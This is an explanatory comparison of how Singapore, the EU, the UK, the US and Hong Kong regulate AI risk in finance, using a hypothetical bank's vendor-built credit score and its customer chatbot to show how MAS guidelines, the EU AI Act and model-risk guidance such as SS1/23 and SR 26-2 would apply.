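# Singapore's AI rules for finance compared with those of the EU, UK, US and Hong Kong

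## Singapore's approach: each firm judges its own AI risks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is Singapore's central bank and supervises its financial industry, including banks, insurers, capital markets firms and payment companies. On 7 October 2026 it issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management (the MAS Guidelines), which set out how it expects these firms to control the AI they use. According to *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026), they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. MAS leaves each firm to assess the risks of its own uses of AI and set its controls to match.

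A hypothetical bank operating in Singapore, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Hong Kong shows how their approaches differ. The bank buys a machine-learning credit score for personal loans from a vendor and launches a customer chatbot that runs on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content). EU law lists credit scoring as a high-risk use and attaches binding duties to it, while in Singapore the bank has to rate the risk of each use itself.

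The MAS Guidelines are supervisory guidance. They set out what the regulator expects of firms, but they are not law, and breaching them does not in itself lead to a fine. They also apply proportionality, meaning that the strictness of a firm's controls should match its size, its use of AI and the risk of each use. MAS expects much less of a small payments company with one AI tool for summarising research than of a bank that uses a model to make lending decisions.

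Regulators worry about AI in lending and insurance partly because a faulty model misjudges everyone it scores, whereas a careless loan officer misjudges a few dozen applicants. The lender also bears the losses from bad loans. Generative AI has added new risks. According to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025), MAS's list included prompt injection (planting instructions in the text a model reads to control its output), data poisoning (corrupting the data that shape its responses) and leaks of customer data to outside AI tools. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also warned in June 2026 that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

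### From principles to guidelines

MAS took eight years to get from general principles to the present text. It began in 2018 with the FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency), which describe the qualities that AI in finance should have. After generative AI became popular in late 2022, MAS started Project MindForge with the industry. The project's first phase ended in November 2023 with a risk framework for generative AI. *From principles to practice*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, treats the later documents as a shift from principles towards expectations that a supervisor can check.

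Most of the evidence for those expectations came from MAS's 2024 review of how major banks were using AI. MAS published the resulting recommendations on 5 December 2024, according to Mondaq's *Managing artificial intelligence*. They treated AI as a branch of model risk management, the practice by which banks list, test, approve and monitor the quantitative models they rely on. According to Fintech News Singapore's *MAS AI risk management guidelines*, the proposed guidelines of November 2025 (the consultation draft) built on that review but extended to insurers, brokers and everyone else MAS supervises. MAS took comments until 31 January 2026.

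On 20 March 2026, MAS published the AI Risk Management Toolkit, a manual for carrying out its AI risk guidelines, before it had settled their final text. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital markets firms and others produced the toolkit, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. It consists mainly of a handbook of 17 "Considerations", each with practices that a firm can adapt. Publishing the toolkit first was useful because large firms had already written down what they thought they could do by the time MAS decided what to ask of them.

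### What MAS asks a firm to do

The final guidelines keep the outline of the consultation draft. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the guidelines' key expectations as overseeing AI with clear accountabilities, managing its risks across the life cycle, managing third-party AI, and applying the guidelines in proportion to risk. The details of each step below come from the draft, mostly from Hogan Lovells' summary of it.

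The board and senior management are responsible for making sure the firm's risk framework is adequate for its use of AI, and they are expected to foster a culture in which staff take AI risk seriously. Tan reports that in the final text, their responsibilities include setting a clear risk appetite, meaning how much AI risk the firm will accept. The draft also called for a dedicated committee, drawn from several functions, at any firm whose overall exposure to AI risk is material.

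Next, the firm has to identify where it uses AI. This is difficult because software bought for another purpose may contain AI. Under the draft, the firm should set clear definitions and criteria so that the lending and marketing departments do not each decide what counts as AI. It should also make particular people responsible for the search. The firm records what they find in an AI inventory, which lists where it uses AI, for what purpose and at what level of risk.

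The firm then rates the risk materiality of each use, MAS's measure of how much that use matters. The draft names three factors:

- Impact is the harm that would follow if the system failed, whether to the firm, its customers or others.
- Complexity depends on the technology, the way the firm applies it and the data that go into it.
- Reliance combines the autonomy of the system with the amount of human oversight in the process around it.

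MAS supplies the factors, and the firm does the weighing.

The rating determines how strict the controls have to be throughout a system's life cycle, from planning to retirement. These controls cover data, explainability, human oversight, testing, cybersecurity and record-keeping. They also cover AI from outside suppliers, where a firm has to consider how openly the supplier explains its handling of the main risks. The firm also needs competent staff and adequate infrastructure to carry out these controls.

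Under the draft, only firms that use AI as an integrated part of their business processes should apply the whole framework, and the rest need only basic policies. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* adds that a branch or subsidiary of a foreign group may use its parent's framework. The example bank could therefore run one framework from its head office, provided that it meets MAS's expectations in Singapore.

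The final text applies in two phases. Firms should meet Sections 3 (oversight) and 4 (risk management systems) from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 (life cycle controls) and 6 (capability) by 7 October 2028.

### What happens to a firm that falls short

The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the draft's recommendations "non-binding". Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the same draft as less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but also says firms "must adopt" detailed controls and predicts major compliance work. Both descriptions are fair, because the draft's recommendations are not legally binding but a sensible bank will treat them as if they were.

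MAS issues legally binding notices and non-binding guidelines. Its general position is that breaching a guideline is not an offence and brings no civil penalty, but that how well a firm follows guidelines may affect MAS's overall assessment of the firm's risk. A poor assessment can lead a supervisor to inspect a bank more often, press it to fix weak controls and view its next application less favourably. If the weak controls also breach a notice or a statute, MAS can use its formal powers under those rules.

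Shortfalls are most likely to come to light during inspections. Hogan Lovells expect MAS to examine AI governance both in routine inspections and in thematic ones, which cover a single subject across several firms. MAS's *Information Paper on Complaints Management Practices* (2026) illustrates the method on a subject other than AI. MAS inspected selected banks and insurers, then published the sound practices it had found and the areas where firms should strengthen their frameworks. Other banks in Singapore could use the paper to anticipate inspectors' questions. The 2024 review of AI followed a similar process, and within two years its findings had fed into guidelines for the whole industry.

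This arrangement depends heavily on MAS checking firms' ratings. A firm that rates the risk of its own systems has some reason to rate it low, and until MAS looks, nobody outside the firm is well placed to notice. Guidelines addressed to banks also do not give a borrower who is refused a loan grounds to sue, so any claim must come from other law.

### Rating the example bank's credit score

The credit score rates high on impact. Its errors can lead the bank to turn away people who would have repaid, or to make many loans that go bad. A score that works worse for some groups of customers than for others also raises the question of fairness, the first of the FEAT principles.

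Complexity is more debatable. The score is a single number based on structured data, so the system is much simpler than the chatbot. But a machine-learning model can pick up combinations of variables that nobody chose, and the vendor may decline to reveal how the model weighs them. A complexity rating of medium to high seems right, with much of the difficulty coming from the vendor's secrecy rather than the mathematics.

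Reliance depends on how the bank chooses to use the score. It is high if a low score triggers an automatic refusal, and lower, at least formally, if a loan officer decides and the score is one input among several. But an officer who follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 provides little oversight, so the bank would need to track how often its officers depart from the score before rating its reliance as lower.

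The credit score is a high-materiality use of AI and central to the bank's business, so the full framework applies. Hogan Lovells lists seven kinds of life cycle control in the draft. For the credit score, they would be roughly as follows.

| Control | What the bank would do |
|---|---|
| Data management | Check that the vendor's data resemble the bank's own applicants in Singapore; settle who may see and use customer data |
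| Transparency and explainability | Make sure staff can give the main reasons for a low score |
| Human oversight | Give loan officers the training and authority to overrule the score, and review how they use it |
| Third-party AI | Find out before signing how the vendor tested the model and what it will disclose later |
| Evaluation and testing | Run the score on the bank's past loans, compare results across customer groups, and repeat the exercise after launch |
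| Technology and cybersecurity | Restrict access by role; prepare for a failure or breach at the vendor |
| Reproducibility and auditability | Keep records from which an independent reviewer could understand the result and possibly repeat it |

The vendor is the weak point in several of these rows. The bank cannot document a development process it never saw, and a contract that shifts blame to the vendor does not reduce the bank's responsibility to MAS. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) confirms that the final text holds firms accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. If the vendor shares too little information, the bank can test the score more thoroughly from outside, rely on it less, or buy a different one.

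The chatbot is far more complex than the credit score, and reliance on it is also high, because its answers reach customers before any employee reads them. But if it only explains fees and opening hours, a wrong answer does less harm than wrongly refusing someone credit. The industry and MAS did not entirely agree on how much the chatbot's complexity should add to its assessed risk.

### The industry's objections

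The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body with about 150 member firms, responded to the consultation on 30 January 2026. ASIFMA (2026) supported proportionality and the life cycle approach, and objected mainly to how far the draft applied them.

ASIFMA argued that risk comes from how a firm uses AI, how much it relies on it and what could go wrong, not from complexity alone. It also called complexity an unreliable measure that would become outdated. The objection has some merit, since a simple rule that rejects every applicant under 25 could do plenty of harm, and techniques that looked exotic a few years ago are now routine. But ASIFMA was warning against making complexity a "primary driver" of the rating, and the draft makes it one of three factors. Complexity also covers a difference in risk that the other two factors miss. If two credit-scoring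 models have the same impact and the same role in loan decisions, the one whose faults a reviewer cannot find is riskier. A sensible compromise would count complexity only to the extent that it makes faults harder to find or correct. MAS's October summary keeps proportionality but does not discuss the factors, so it is unclear whether complexity still has the same role as in the draft.

ASIFMA wanted MAS to distinguish between AI that a firm buys and AI that a supplier uses while providing another service. It argued that so much ordinary business software now contains AI that the draft would cover a very wide range of suppliers. The credit score is clearly AI that the bank buys. A printing company that uses AI to schedule the delivery of the bank's letters is an example of the second kind, and the bank would probably gain little from keeping a life cycle file on the printer's software.

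MAS did not accept the narrower scope, at least for accountability. According to CNA, the final text covers AI used in the services a firm delivers, including AI that third parties operate. This rule is better for customers, because someone harmed by a faulty system does not care whether the bank bought it or a contractor ran it. The reference to delivered services may still exclude the printer's scheduling software, and proportionality should keep the demands light where AI is incidental. Firms will probably learn from inspections exactly where the boundary lies.

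ASIFMA's objection to the AI inventory was more practical. It feared an "immense operational burden" if firms had to record every attribute of every use, and suggested full entries for higher-risk uses and minimal ones for the rest. It also asked whether several AI agents (systems that plan and carry out steps with limited human direction) running on one underlying system would need separate entries. The suggestion of shorter entries is reasonable, but in making it ASIFMA concedes MAS's main point that the inventory must include every use, since a firm cannot know that a use is low-risk until it has found it and assessed it at least briefly. The final text still calls for firms to identify and assess their AI risks in the first phase.

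ASIFMA objected most firmly to the dedicated committee, which it considered unnecessary. It said most firms already have risk or cybersecurity committees that bring the relevant functions together, and that international groups often run theirs at regional or global level. The objection is hard to dispute, since a new committee with the same members as an old one would mostly add meetings. The important thing is that someone with authority considers the lending, legal and technological sides of the credit score together. In its October summary, MAS asks for effective oversight "with clear accountabilities", which an existing committee could provide. The summary is too short to show whether the more detailed provisions still call for a separate body in firms with material exposure.

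Firms want the freedom to judge their own AI risks and some assurance that MAS will not judge those risks differently afterwards. Guidelines of this kind can give them that freedom but only limited assurance. This difficulty affects the whole approach and recurs throughout ASIFMA's response, which asked MAS to clarify when a business process is "materially dependent" on AI and, in the same paragraph, cautioned it against definitions and thresholds that would constrain firms.

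The clearest change from the draft to the final text is the timetable. MAS had proposed 12 months for everything, but it kept that period only for oversight and risk management systems and allowed 24 months for life cycle controls and capability. The order is logical, since a bank cannot fit controls to risks that it has not yet rated. It also means that between October 2027 and October 2028 the example bank could have its credit score in the inventory with a high rating and still be on schedule while building the controls required for that rating. Checks on the vendor may also not be due until October 2028, because the draft placed third-party AI among the life cycle controls.

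## The European Union: duties fixed by law for credit scoring and insurance

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classifies any AI system intended for certain listed purposes as high-risk, regardless of how a bank would rate its risk. The Act places binding duties for these systems on the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it in its work. In the running example, the vendor is the provider of the credit score and the bank is the deployer.

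The European Commission's *AI Act* web page argues for legislation on the grounds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so people struggle to tell whether it has treated them unfairly. The Commission considers the protection in existing law insufficient. A rejected loan applicant, for example, does not know which variables counted against her, and the lender may not know either. Recital 58 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives discrimination as the main concern, including the risk that a system will perpetuate historical patterns of it.

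A bank that assesses its own risks has much more reason to worry about loans that go bad than about good borrowers it wrongly turns away, because it never sees the repayments those borrowers would have made. These applicants also have no say in the assessment. This is the best argument for having the legislature decide which uses are high-risk and give rights to the people affected.

### Which uses the law lists

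Two entries in point 5 of the Act's Annex III matter to finance. The first covers systems intended to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score" (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), except those used to detect financial fraud. Natural persons are individuals, not companies. The second covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

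The boundaries of these entries are still somewhat provisional because they depend on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, as the Commission acknowledges in their general principles, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

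The draft covers credit scores for ordinary loans, mortgages, overdrafts and higher credit card limits. It excludes lending to companies, even where the owner personally backs the loan, the valuation of collateral, and the monitoring of loans already granted. It also excludes premium credit cards and loans for leisure or travel. A system intended for both essential and non-essential credit is high-risk, so the exclusion for leisure and travel loans is of little use to the example bank, whose personal loans can pay for either a new boiler or a holiday.

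The list does not cover models that only calculate how much capital a bank must hold against its loans, or systems that only set the price of a loan, even if the pricing uses a credit score. It does cover a system that does either of these things and also scores applicants.

An insurance system is high-risk if it either assesses risk or sets premiums for life or health insurance. Under the draft, this insurance includes private long-term care cover, personal pensions and the life insurance that lenders often sell with a large loan. Motor and home insurance are not covered, nor are claims management and product design. The law firm William Fry points out that the insurance entry has no exception for fraud detection. A pricing system that also looks for fraud therefore remains high-risk, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system.

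Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do only minor work. A system qualifies if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment without affecting its substance.

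The provider decides whether a condition applies, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Software that sorts applicants' payslips into folders could qualify, but a credit-scoring system could not, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or economic situation. The exclusion applies even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Under the MAS consultation draft, by contrast, human oversight lowers the reliance factor in a system's risk rating.

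### What the vendor and the bank each have to do

Most of the work falls on the vendor, which knows how it built the score. The main duties for the personal loan score are divided as follows.

| Duty | Vendor | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to applicants throughout the score's life | Follow the instructions, monitor the score and stop using it if a serious risk appears |
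| Data quality | Use relevant, representative data and examine them for bias | Ensure that the applicant data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Documentation | Write a technical file and instructions; build in automatic logs | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the score so that people can understand and override it | Appoint competent staff with the authority to override it |
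| Conformity assessment | Check the score against the Act and sign a declaration before selling it | No separate duty |
| Registration | Enter the score in the EU database | No duty for a private bank |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No duty | Complete it before first use and notify the supervisor of the results |
| Information and explanation | Give the bank the information it needs to interpret the score | Tell applicants about the score and explain decisions on request |

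The vendor of a credit score carries out its own conformity assessment. In its 2026 amendment to the Act, the EU notes that only biometric systems, among the Annex III uses, currently involve outside assessment bodies. The EU classifies the risk itself but still relies on firms to judge whether they have controlled it. Singapore's rules have the same weakness, although in the EU a false declaration breaks the law.

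The vendor's duties in the EU also help the bank, because the vendor must supply instructions that cover the score's accuracy and known limitations. In Singapore the bank has to negotiate for information about how the score works. If the bank puts its own name on the score or substantially modifies it, the bank becomes the provider and takes on the vendor's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original vendor then has to give the bank adequate technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing.

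In the fundamental rights impact assessment, the bank has to describe how it will use the score, whom it could harm and what it will do if that harm occurs. A method the Commission has published for rights assessments by EU-funded AI researchers may indicate how this could work. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method rates likelihood and severity on a four-level scale for each right and does not average the results across rights. If the bank took the same approach, good privacy protection could not make up for a high risk of discrimination. The amended Act lets the bank reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment it carries out under data protection law.

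To check the score for ethnic bias, the bank may need data on ethnicity, which EU law protects closely. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendment extends the permission to deployers because their actions can also cause bias. The bank may use the data only where strictly necessary and must delete it afterwards. The change is sensible because a vendor that tested its score on the general population may have missed bias among this bank's applicants.

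A refused borrower can ask the bank for a clear explanation of the score's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not entitle her to a loan or a copy of the model, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, which data protection law partly does. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. That ruling would probably still apply to a bank that used the 99-in-100 loan officer from the Singapore example.

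### Banking rules, supervisors and fines

Banks already have to manage their models under banking law, and the Act lets them count some of that work toward its own requirements. If the example bank built its own score, complying with banking rules on internal governance would satisfy most of the Act's requirement for a quality management system. The bank would still have to meet the Act's own requirements for risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting of serious incidents. As a deployer, it can meet its monitoring duty by following the same governance rules and keep the logs with its other regulatory records. This relief does not extend to technology vendors that are not financial institutions.

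In November 2025 the European Banking Authority, which writes common standards for EU bank supervision, published a comparison of the Act with banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions and described the two as complementary, though it expected firms to have to do some work to combine them. Banks can fairly cite this as evidence that much of the Act is familiar, but not that it is redundant, because capital rules mainly address whether a score predicts losses across a portfolio, and a score can do that well while misjudging a small group of applicants.

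The national financial supervisor enforces the Act against banks and insurers for AI systems directly connected with their financial services, unless the member state chooses another authority. A different authority will usually supervise a vendor that is not a financial firm. Two authorities could therefore examine the same credit-scoring system, one by reviewing the vendor's technical file and the other by reviewing the bank's lending.

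Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The limit for large firms is the higher of the two, so a bank with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. The Act's list of breaches that carry this maximum includes breaches of the general duties of providers and deployers, but not failure to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, so the penalty for a bank that skips the assessment depends on national law.

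### The delay, and the systems that escape

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were taking too long to set up. A vendor that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, only in October 2026.

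Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time. Consumer groups, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, objected to leaving people without the promised protections for longer. The missing standards are a fair reason to give vendors more time but a weaker reason to delay the bank's duties, because a bank can train its loan officers and consider whom a score might harm without a technical standard.

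The delay does not cover the Act's transparency rules, so customers who use the chatbot must know that they are dealing with AI. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Put Financial Institutions on Compliance Front Line* (2026). Under the draft guidelines, the chatbot could explain the application form, and even how particular answers might affect the chance of approval, without being high-risk, as long as it played no part in the credit assessment.

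The amendment's treatment of existing systems may matter more than the new date. A high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. The cutoff applies to the date the vendor first sold the model, so the vendor can keep selling identical copies afterwards. The example bank could buy an old, unchanged scoring model in 2029, and neither the bank nor the vendor would have to meet the Act's high-risk duties, though data protection law would still apply.

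How long this exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. The European Commission says in its draft that the definition of "material change" in the rules on banks' capital models will be relevant. Lenders normally update their scores as borrowers and the economy change, so many old models should lose the exemption eventually. But the rule gives vendors a reason to put off redesigning a score that has become less accurate. By contrast, MAS's inventory covers every use of AI, whatever the system's age.

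### Should a list or the firm decide what is high-risk?

Suppose a bank uses a simple AI score to decide whether existing customers can raise their credit card limit from €2,000 to €2,200. A mistake would cause most of them little trouble, but the EU still lists this use as high-risk, and the exemption does not apply because the system profiles people. The bank also cannot argue that the amount is trivial, since the draft guidelines rule out any general test of harm beyond the exemption's four conditions. Under MAS's approach, the bank could rate the impact as low and apply lighter controls. That is the better result here, although the bank should still check whether the score consistently disadvantages one group, since many small refusals can add up to serious discrimination.

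Motor insurance is not on the EU's list, although drivers are legally required to have it. If an AI pricing system charges someone in a rural area far too much, she may be unable to get to work, which could hurt her more than being refused a €200 increase in credit. A firm using MAS's factors should rate the impact as high. Loan pricing raises a similar problem, because an interest rate that an applicant cannot afford has much the same effect as a refusal.

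Existing insurance law still applies to insurance AI that the Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk. In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion on AI governance to national supervisors, explaining how that law applies. The opinion creates no new duties. EIOPA asks insurers to assess the risk of each use, considering factors such as the number of customers affected and whether the insurance is compulsory. It also asks them to choose proportionate controls for matters such as data, fairness, explainability and human oversight. For motor insurance, the EU's approach looks a lot like Singapore's, and the driver does not get the Act's right to an explanation.

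While the Act was being negotiated, Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, opposed putting insurance on the list, arguing that existing law already dealt with the risks. EIOPA's opinion gives that argument some support, since it relies on existing law for every other kind of insurance. But general duties of good governance do not give a person refused life cover the specific rights that the Act does. The industry's argument about proportionality is stronger, as the credit card example shows.

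Critics on the other side thought the Act left too much to companies. In September 2023 more than 100 civil society groups urged legislators to remove the exemption that became Article 6(3), warning that providers would use it to avoid the law by classifying their own systems as exempt. The final text resolves much of this problem for credit scores because systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, and authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid its duties. The objection still partly applies to tools that are not clearly on the list of high-risk uses, because the provider makes the first judgement and an authority may never review it.

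The law should decide whether a borrower has rights, because rights that depend on the lender's own risk rating are worth little. Firms can better judge how much testing a particular score needs, and a legal list will always be slow to catch new uses. The Commission can add to Annex III, but only within its eight existing areas, and Parliament or the Council can block an addition. A short legal list would therefore work best as a minimum, with firms still obliged to assess everything outside it. MAS could move in that direction by requiring firms always to rate personal lending as high risk. The example bank would already rate its loan score that way, so the change would affect only lenders that would otherwise rate theirs lower.

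## The United Kingdom and the United States: AI treated as a bank model

Unlike the EU, neither the United Kingdom nor the United States has a national law that lists high-risk uses of AI in finance. Bank supervisors in both countries treat a machine-learning credit score as another model, and expect banks to manage it much like the formulas that forecast losses or value bonds. This approach grew out of SR 11-7, US guidance issued in 2011. US regulators withdrew it in April 2026, but many of its ideas survive in its replacement and in the UK's rules.

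### The 2011 guidance and the case for it

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in 2011. The guidance, titled *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to input data to produce quantitative estimates. Credit scoring fits this definition because it uses application data to estimate the chance of default, whether a statistician or an algorithm chose the variables.

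The agencies traced model risk to errors and misuse. Errors can enter at any stage, from the choice of data to the code. Misuse means applying a sound model where it does not belong, as when a lender uses a score built on salaried workers to assess the self-employed. A bank can also end up misusing a model because its customers or the economy have changed.

The main safeguard was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The agencies thought this worked better when the challengers were separate from the developers, which is the reason for independent validation, or testing by people who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval. They did not rely on a model's users to challenge it, because users rarely question results that favour them. For example, a lending team with sales targets will complain if a model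 rejects too many applicants, but not if it approves too many.

The case for handling AI this way is that large banks already know how to test models. They have inventories, validators and committees that can reject a model, and a separate AI regime would put the same credit-scoring model through two sets of checks. The rules for a model would also depend on whether it counts as AI, although a crude scorecard from the 1990s can be just as bad for applicants as machine learning. Model rules cover both, whereas the MAS Guidelines and the EU's Act cover only AI.

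### SS1/23 in the United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers for financial soundness, issued its own version in 2023. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, is supervisory guidance that took effect on 17 May 2024. Under its five principles, a bank should:

- keep an inventory of its models and sort them into tiers by risk;
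- have its board decide how much model risk to accept and put a senior manager in charge;
- set standards for developing and using models, and test their data, assumptions and results regularly;
- have independent validators challenge its models on a continuing basis;
- have procedures for adjusting or restricting models that perform badly.

The senior manager should be the most senior person responsible for the risks of the bank's models. Firms thought the chief risk officer would usually be the best choice, according to the PRA's policy statement responding to comments on its proposals. The responsibility goes into the manager's formal statement of duties, and UK regulators can discipline senior managers personally. This gives one person at the bank a strong reason to scrutinise the credit score, and it is more specific than MAS's request for "clear accountabilities".

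SS1/23 applies only to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It does not cover insurers, credit unions or the UK branches of foreign banks. The example bank is therefore covered if it has a UK subsidiary with such a permission, but not if it lends through a branch. The permission need not relate to personal loans, because approval of a model for trading risk brings every other model into scope. A specialist lender that scores all its customers with machine learning but uses the standard capital formulas is not covered.

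This boundary is hard to defend as a way of finding risky AI, and the PRA did not choose it for that purpose. The PRA had proposed to cover all banks, with lighter treatment for small ones, but had not yet settled which banks would count as small. It promised an update for banks outside the boundary and noted that they must already manage their model risks.

The PRA wrote SS1/23 with AI in mind. The statement's definition of a model includes methods whose output is qualitative, which SR 11-7 did not cover. The PRA said it wanted to include machine-learning systems such as those that recommend products to customers. Under this definition, the chatbot could count as a model. When rating a model's complexity, a bank may consider how easily people can understand the model and whether its design or data could introduce bias. Developers should make sure the data contain no "inappropriate bias".

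### The American revision of 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, validation and monitoring, but has a narrower scope and less firm expectations.

Only "complex" quantitative methods now count as models. Simple arithmetic and rule-based software do not count unless they rest on statistical, economic or financial theory, so a rule that rejects every applicant under 25 would not be a model. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, although it may be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities. They excluded generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other kinds of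 AI, including the credit score.

The agencies also state that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SS1/23 (2023) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Methods that produce quantitative estimates | Methods that produce quantitative or qualitative output | Complex methods that produce quantitative estimates |
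| Which banks | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | UK-incorporated firms with approved capital models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Covered if it fits the definition | Excluded |
| If a bank falls short | Supervisors could criticise it | Supervisors can press it to improve | No criticism for that alone |

The best argument for the change is that banks had come to treat guidance as binding rules. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to a 2025 clarification in which the OCC told small banks that the old guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. A bank that revalidates a harmless model every year out of caution has less time to check its credit-scoring model. There is also a case for leaving out generative AI, since tests designed for numerical estimates are not much use for checking whether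 a chatbot will mislead a customer.

SR 26-2 excludes the chatbot but leaves the bank to choose suitable controls for it through its own governance. This resembles MAS's approach, but without detailed expectations that a supervisor might check the bank against. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future". The request would only collect views, so any guidance would take longer.

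The promise not to criticise is the weakest part of the revision. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit-scoring model should be able to criticise the bank before the omission becomes an unsafe practice or breaks a law. The agencies could have given banks more freedom over how to validate models without giving up that power. The UK has kept it. In its supervisory priorities for 2026, the Bank of England told international banks with shortcomings in model risk management to make fixing them a priority.

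### The law behind a refusal

American lenders still face binding law on credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974, prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion and, with some exceptions, age. It applies to lenders of every size, and it would apply to the crude rule against under-25s that SR 26-2 does not count as a model.

A lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and an applicant it refuses is entitled to the specific reasons. Under the Act's implementing rules, the lender must identify what counted against her, such as high existing debt or a short credit history, and cannot simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The Act makes no exception when a vendor keeps its model secret. A refused American borrower therefore has something close to the EU's right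 to an explanation, though the EU's version also covers the role the AI system played.

The Act offers less certain protection when a score uses no forbidden characteristic but still leads lenders to refuse one group far more often. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the Act prohibits such unintended effects, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the implementing rules, proposed removing claims based on these effects from the rules.

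### The example bank's credit score in both countries

This comparison assumes the bank is large enough for SR 26-2 to apply and has a UK subsidiary within the scope of SS1/23. In the UK, the bank first assigns the score to a tier based on materiality and complexity. Materiality there depends on the size of the loan book, the number of customers and the model's importance to the bank's decisions and finances. In the US, materiality depends on the model's purpose and exposure (how much its output affects the business). Personal loans may be a small part of a large bank's balance sheet, so a bank that looked mainly at the size of the loan book could place the score in a middle tier, even though the number of customers is a reason to place it higher.

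The PRA expects validators to reassess each model's tier independently, which is a useful check on a team that wants less scrutiny of its own model. In October 2025 the PRA met 21 firms to discuss AI. The slides from those meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), describe firms whose policies rated all AI models as at least medium in complexity but whose inventories listed some as low. The PRA did not publish how many firms did this. These firms had established model risk teams, whereas MAS is asking for similar self-ratings from many firms that have never had such a team.

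To validate the score, the bank would start with the vendor's evidence. In the UK, it should satisfy itself that the score has been validated as strictly as its own models, check that the vendor's data are relevant to its customers, and validate its own use of the score. The PRA accepts that vendors need not reveal proprietary information, but their documents must be detailed enough for the bank to validate its use of the score. The US agencies also consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, even if it never sees the code. In the US, validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using the model earlier if it limits or closely monitors it.

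The bank would then compare the score's predictions with what borrowers repaid, which it can do only for the loans it made. To check its refusals, it could lend to a small random sample of applicants just below the cutoff, or use credit records to see how people it refused later repaid other lenders. Neither SS1/23 nor SR 26-2 specifically calls for this, but without it the bank could validate the score thoroughly and still not notice that it was refusing people who would have repaid, the mistake that matters most to applicants.

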